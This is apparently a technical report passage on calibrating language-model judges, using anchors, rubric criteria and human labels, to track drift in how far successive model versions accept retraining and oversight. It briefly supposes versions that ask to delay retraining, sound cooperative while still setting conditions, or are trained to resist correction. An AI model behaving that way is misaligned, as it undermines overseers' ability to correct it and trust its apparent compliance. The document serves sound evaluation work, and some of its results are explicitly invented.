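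Schools already use this method to grade writing. No More Marking's *Using anchors to link judging sessions* describes the process on the company's platform, where teachers compare pupils' scripts in pairs. A new session includes some scripts from an earlier one as anchors, with their old scores fixed, which puts both sessions on one scale. One anchor is not enough, and the guide reports very stable links when about one script in five was an anchor. No More Marking's *How to add public anchors to an in-house task* describes a shared set of scripts that places a school's own results on a national scale. AI companies could share labelled replies in the same way.

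England's exam regulator tested how accurately head-to-head comparisons can link two scales. In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), examiners compared scripts from two test papers in 17 exercises, and researchers used the verdicts to work out which marks on the two papers were equivalent. Most of the results closely matched a statistical link based on shared questions. This was a fairly easy test of the method, because the papers differed in difficulty by at most about 4% of the marks. Some earlier studies suggested that examiners favour work on easier papers, which is a reason to compare model versions only on the same prompts.

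Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used anchors to put experts' judgments of 150 Chinese paintings on a fixed scale. The experts rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. For anchors, the researchers chose paintings rated 2, 3 or 4 on which the experts agreed most, and left out the two ends of the scale. They then maximised

log-likelihood − λ Σ (qᵢ − q̄ᵢ)²

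where the sum covers the anchors, qᵢ is an anchor's fitted strength, q̄ᵢ is the position its rating implies, and λ sets how strongly the fit pulls the two together. With this penalty, an anchor can move if the verdicts clearly contradict its rating. Holding it exactly in place would push the error onto the other paintings.

The Elo and Bradley-Terry scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without. This closer agreement doesn't prove the scale was right, because both methods used the same anchors. The anchors hardly affected the order of the paintings, with rank correlations of about 0.99 or more between every pair of fits. An auditor should therefore expect anchors to show what level a version has reached, but not to make verdicts more sensitive to drift.

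The scale's unit can also be a convention. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), which merges head-to-head verdicts and ratings of video quality, scales its scores so that a one-point lead means a 75% chance of winning a comparison.

### Using pass-or-fail criteria

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, fix the scale with yes-or-no criteria instead of labelled examples. They wanted to grade search results. A judge can order the documents found for one query, but the strengths for two different queries have no common zero or unit. Their method has three steps:

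1. For each query, the judge rates documents in groups of ten. The researchers use only the differences within each group, turn them into win probabilities and fit Bradley-Terry strengths.
2. The judge checks each document against five criteria of increasing strictness. The easiest asks whether the document is on topic, and the hardest whether it treats the topic in depth.
3. An item-response model connects the strengths to the criteria. Exam researchers use such models to place candidates and questions on one scale. Here the documents are the candidates and the criteria are the questions.

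The model for the third step is

P(document i passes criterion c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ_c(τθᵢ + α − β_c)))

where θᵢ is the document's Bradley-Terry strength, β_c is the criterion's difficulty, and γ_c is how sharply the criterion separates good documents from bad ones. The criteria keep the same β and γ for every query. Each query has its own α, which sets the zero, and its own τ, which sets the unit. Because τ is positive, the calibration never changes the order of documents within a query.

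In the company's case, one criterion might be that the model accepts retraining without asking for a delay. Suppose this criterion has a difficulty of 1.5 and γ is 1. In the earlier direct comparison, V12 was about 0.5 log-odds below V0. If V12's calibrated position is 2.0 and V0's is 2.5, they pass on 62% and 73% of prompts. If the positions are 5.0 and 5.5, they pass on 97% and 98%. The head-to-head result is the same in both cases, but the company would probably worry only about the first.

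Schmidt and colleagues measured calibration error as the average gap between predicted and observed pass rates. It fell from 0.371 for raw strengths to 0.017 after calibration. Both figures use the judge's own answers to the criteria, so the improvement shows that the model describes the judge well, whether or not the judge is right. The raw strengths were also easy to improve on, since they had not been placed on the pass-rate scale. A better test used 7,080 grades from 46 people who had not seen the judge's scores, and it gave an error of 0.054 after calibration. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795.

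The criteria alone separated about as many pairs of search systems as the full method did. The head-to-head step mainly ordered documents that the criteria had left tied. If the same is true of model values, adding head-to-head verdicts to a good set of criteria would barely help an auditor detect a change in a version's average score.

Schmidt and colleagues suggest applying their method to leaderboards that compare chatbots, but they tested it only on search. For model values, several conditions would have to hold:

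- **The criteria measure one quality.** A reply that passes a strict criterion should usually pass the easier ones. Promptness, conditions and help, which moved in different directions in the earlier trade-off, would each need their own scale.
- **The replies differ enough.** Most queries had about 150 candidate documents, from irrelevant to excellent. Twelve versions might all pass every criterion on a given prompt, which would leave almost nothing from which to estimate that prompt's α and τ. The company could estimate one pair of values for all prompts, or add some deliberately poor replies.
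- **The judge applies the criteria consistently.** Scores are comparable only within one fit, and new documents require new judgments and a refit. Adding V13 could therefore move V0 on the chart. Keeping the old β and γ would prevent much of that movement, but only if the judge still read the criteria as before.

### Calibrating to human labels

Anchors and criteria both depend on how the judge reads a reply. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tie its scores to a more trusted source. A cheap judge scores every reply, and an expensive source, ideally people, labels a small share of them. The researchers fit a curve f that converts the judge's score S into the expected label Y. In its simplest form, the curve may rise or stay level but never fall. The estimated average is then

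average of f(S) over all replies + average of (Y − f(S)) over the labelled replies

The second term corrects any remaining average error. For each labelled reply, the researchers use a curve fitted without that reply, so the reply's own label can't influence the curve.

The test used five configurations of Llama models and 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 supplying the expensive labels in place of people. In 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals based on the cheap judge's raw scores never contained the true average. After calibration, intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration curve contained it about 95% of the time. The raw scores put 91% of pairs of configurations in the right order, and the best calibrated version raised this to 94%. As with the paintings, calibration improved the level of the scores far more than their order.

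A curve fitted on one version may be wrong for the next. If V12 has learned to sound cooperative while still setting conditions, the judge may overrate it, an error that V0's labels could not reveal. Landesberg and Narayan recommend an audit with 50 to 200 fresh labels for each new configuration or time period. If the labels differ from the calibrated scores on average, the evaluator should either fit a new curve or not report a level. In their test, the audit detected a deliberately unhelpful configuration that the calibrated judge had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

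Passing the audit does not rule out a bias as large as the drift. Suppose the differences between people's labels and the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 rubric points. An audit with 100 labels would then reliably detect an average error only if it were about 0.22 points or more, while the company can detect a drift of 0.24 points with its 200 prompts. The advantage of human labels is that they remain useful after the judge is replaced, because the company can fit the new judge's curve to the same labels.

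Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, adapts this method to estimate how often people, or another trusted source, would prefer one version to another. For each prompt, the evaluator takes the difference z between the judge's two scores, or the judge's direct preference, and converts it into a win probability:

m(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βz))

The labelled pairs determine β, and the average of m(z) over all prompts is the estimated win rate. The formula is symmetric, so V12's win rate against V0 and V0's against V12 add up to 100%.

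Sood reanalysed a public sample of Landesberg and Narayan's data, in which 61% of the cheap judge's scores for labelled replies were exactly 0.85. When two replies had different scores, the higher one matched GPT-5's preference 73.6% of the time. Among replies to the same prompt, the judge was right in 22 of 26 untied comparisons: all 18 that involved the deliberately unhelpful configuration, but only four of the other eight, which is no better than chance. This sample therefore gives little reason to trust the method for versions that are close together. Sood also notes that a win rate is not enough when a decision depends on an absolute safety threshold.

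### Showing the judge a scored example

A simpler aid is to include an already scored reply in the judge's instructions. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had judges score four replies to each question and counted how often the correct one got the highest score. Adding one scored example raised accuracy from 71.7% to between 72.4% and 73.8%. When they averaged eight scores per reply, the example made almost no difference (81.7% with the best type of example and 81.5% without). One sentence stating what to look for helped more, raising accuracy by 3.0 points with single scores and 2.1 points with averages of eight.

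The test measured accuracy in choosing among replies and did not check whether the scale stays fixed over months. Lail and Markham also changed the example from question to question. A company that wants a steady scale should use the same examples every time, and it would still need to rescore stored replies to check whether the judge has changed.

### A protocol for twelve versions

Suppose the company has twelve versions, V0 to V11, and 200 prompts about accepting oversight. It could combine rubric scores with anchored head-to-head verdicts as follows:

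1. Store every version's reply to every prompt, and have the judge score each reply on the rubric.
2. Prepare three anchor replies for each prompt, at levels 2, 4 and 6. Have several people label each one without seeing the others' labels, and replace any on which they disagree.
3. Have the judge compare every version with all three anchors, in both orders.
4. Fit the Bradley-Terry model with the anchors held at 2, 4 and 6, and estimate s from the verdicts.
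5. Compare each version with the one before it, and add a few distant pairs, such as V0 with V6, V6 with V11, and V0 with V11.
6. Check whether the loops are consistent. If they are, fit all the verdicts together.

The oversight rubric describes only levels 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the company has to define levels 2, 4 and 6. A level-6 reply might accept the retraining but say it would have preferred a review first. Anchors at these levels are useful because they separate the described ones. A reply that beats the level-6 anchor is roughly a 7, one that beats the level-4 anchor is at least a 5, and one that beats the level-2 anchor is at least a 3.

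Anchors can restore the information about severity that ordinary verdicts lose. In an earlier example, one update lowered 30 replies from 7 to 5 and another lowered 10 replies from 7 to 1. With an accurate judge, the first version would lose only to the level-6 anchors, on 30 prompts. The second would lose to all three anchors on the same 10 prompts. The company should publish the win rate against each of the three anchors, because a single fitted position would hide this difference.

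Here are invented results for two of the versions:

| Version | Wins against level 2 | Wins against level 4 | Wins against level 6 | Fitted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 197 | 181 | 110 | 6.2 |
| V11 | 194 | 170 | 80 | 5.6 |

One level equals about 1.0 log-odds in this fit. V11 is 0.6 levels below V0, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9 if the labels are exact and the verdicts are independent. The fit also predicts that V11 would beat V0 on about 71 prompts, which the company can check against the direct comparison. Because each reply is compared with three anchors, the company again has to resample whole prompts to get the right interval.

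The number of judge calls depends on the comparisons the company chooses:

| Part | Calculation | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores | 12 × 200 | 2,400 |
| Adjacent pairs | 11 × 200 × 2 | 4,400 |
| Three distant pairs | 3 × 200 × 2 | 1,200 |
| Anchor comparisons | 12 × 3 × 200 × 2 | 14,400 |
| Whole protocol | | 22,400 |
| Every pair of versions, for comparison | 66 × 200 × 2 | 26,400 |

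The protocol's verdicts would cost about $67 in total at the 0.3 cents each that Han and Kim paid. The human labels would cost much more. If three people each labelled all 600 anchors at a minute per anchor, the labelling would take 30 person-hours, plus the time to write the replies. Using anchors on only 50 randomly chosen prompts would cut the labelling to 7.5 person-hours and the anchor comparisons to 3,600 calls, but it would double the error of each position estimated from the anchors alone.

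If the rubric works well, the anchors are hard to justify for measuring drift alone. Paired rubric scores for V0 and V11 would give an interval about half as wide, using 400 calls instead of 2,400. Anchors are more useful when the judge makes stable comparisons but gives unstable scores, or when the company wants to know what level a win rate represents.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses a similar layout to judge whether answers are correct. The judge compares each model's answer with those of a weak, a medium and a strong model, in both orders. As anchors, labelled replies suit the company better than whole models because the level of each reply is known for every prompt. But if people write the anchors and the judge prefers the polished style of a language model, every version will look too accepting. The company can reduce this bias by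 taking anchors from its own models, including test copies trained to resist correction.

Anchors, like a distant reference version, lose their value once nearly every version beats them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified the least informative opponents from ten prompts, so the company can test its anchors before running the full set of prompts. If it adds new anchors later, it should keep some old ones for a while to connect the two scales.

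If the company already has two sets of rubric scores on different scales, it can link them with fewer verdicts. *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales* (2021) describes a method in which examiners see a new pair of marked scripts each time, one from each of two exams, and decide which is better. A logistic regression then estimates the difference in marks at which the two scripts are equally likely to be judged better. In simulations, using each script only once was more accurate than comparing a small sample of scripts many times. The company could use this method to link scores from a judge that is no longer available to scores from its replacement, but if it has all the old replies, rescoring them with the new judge is simpler.

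### Which design to use

| Situation | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| One update | Paired rubric differences, or head-to-head verdicts in both orders |
| Many updates | Rubric scores for every version, plus verdicts against V0 and the previous version |
| Large expected change | Rubric scores on about 200 prompts, with the share of replies at each level |
| Small expected change | Many more prompts, with graded verdicts or averages of the judge's possible scores |
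| Rubric scores spread over several levels | Paired rubric differences as the main measure |
| Nearly all replies at the top of the rubric | Harder prompts first, then head-to-head verdicts between versions |
| Stable judge | Stored scores compared directly, with anchor replies rescored at each update |
| Judge replaced, or likely to change without notice | All stored replies judged again by one judge, with human-labelled anchors as a check |
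| Pass mark needed | Rubric scores or anchored strengths, checked against fresh human labels for the new version |
| No pass mark needed | Paired rubric differences from V0, or strengths with V0 set to zero |
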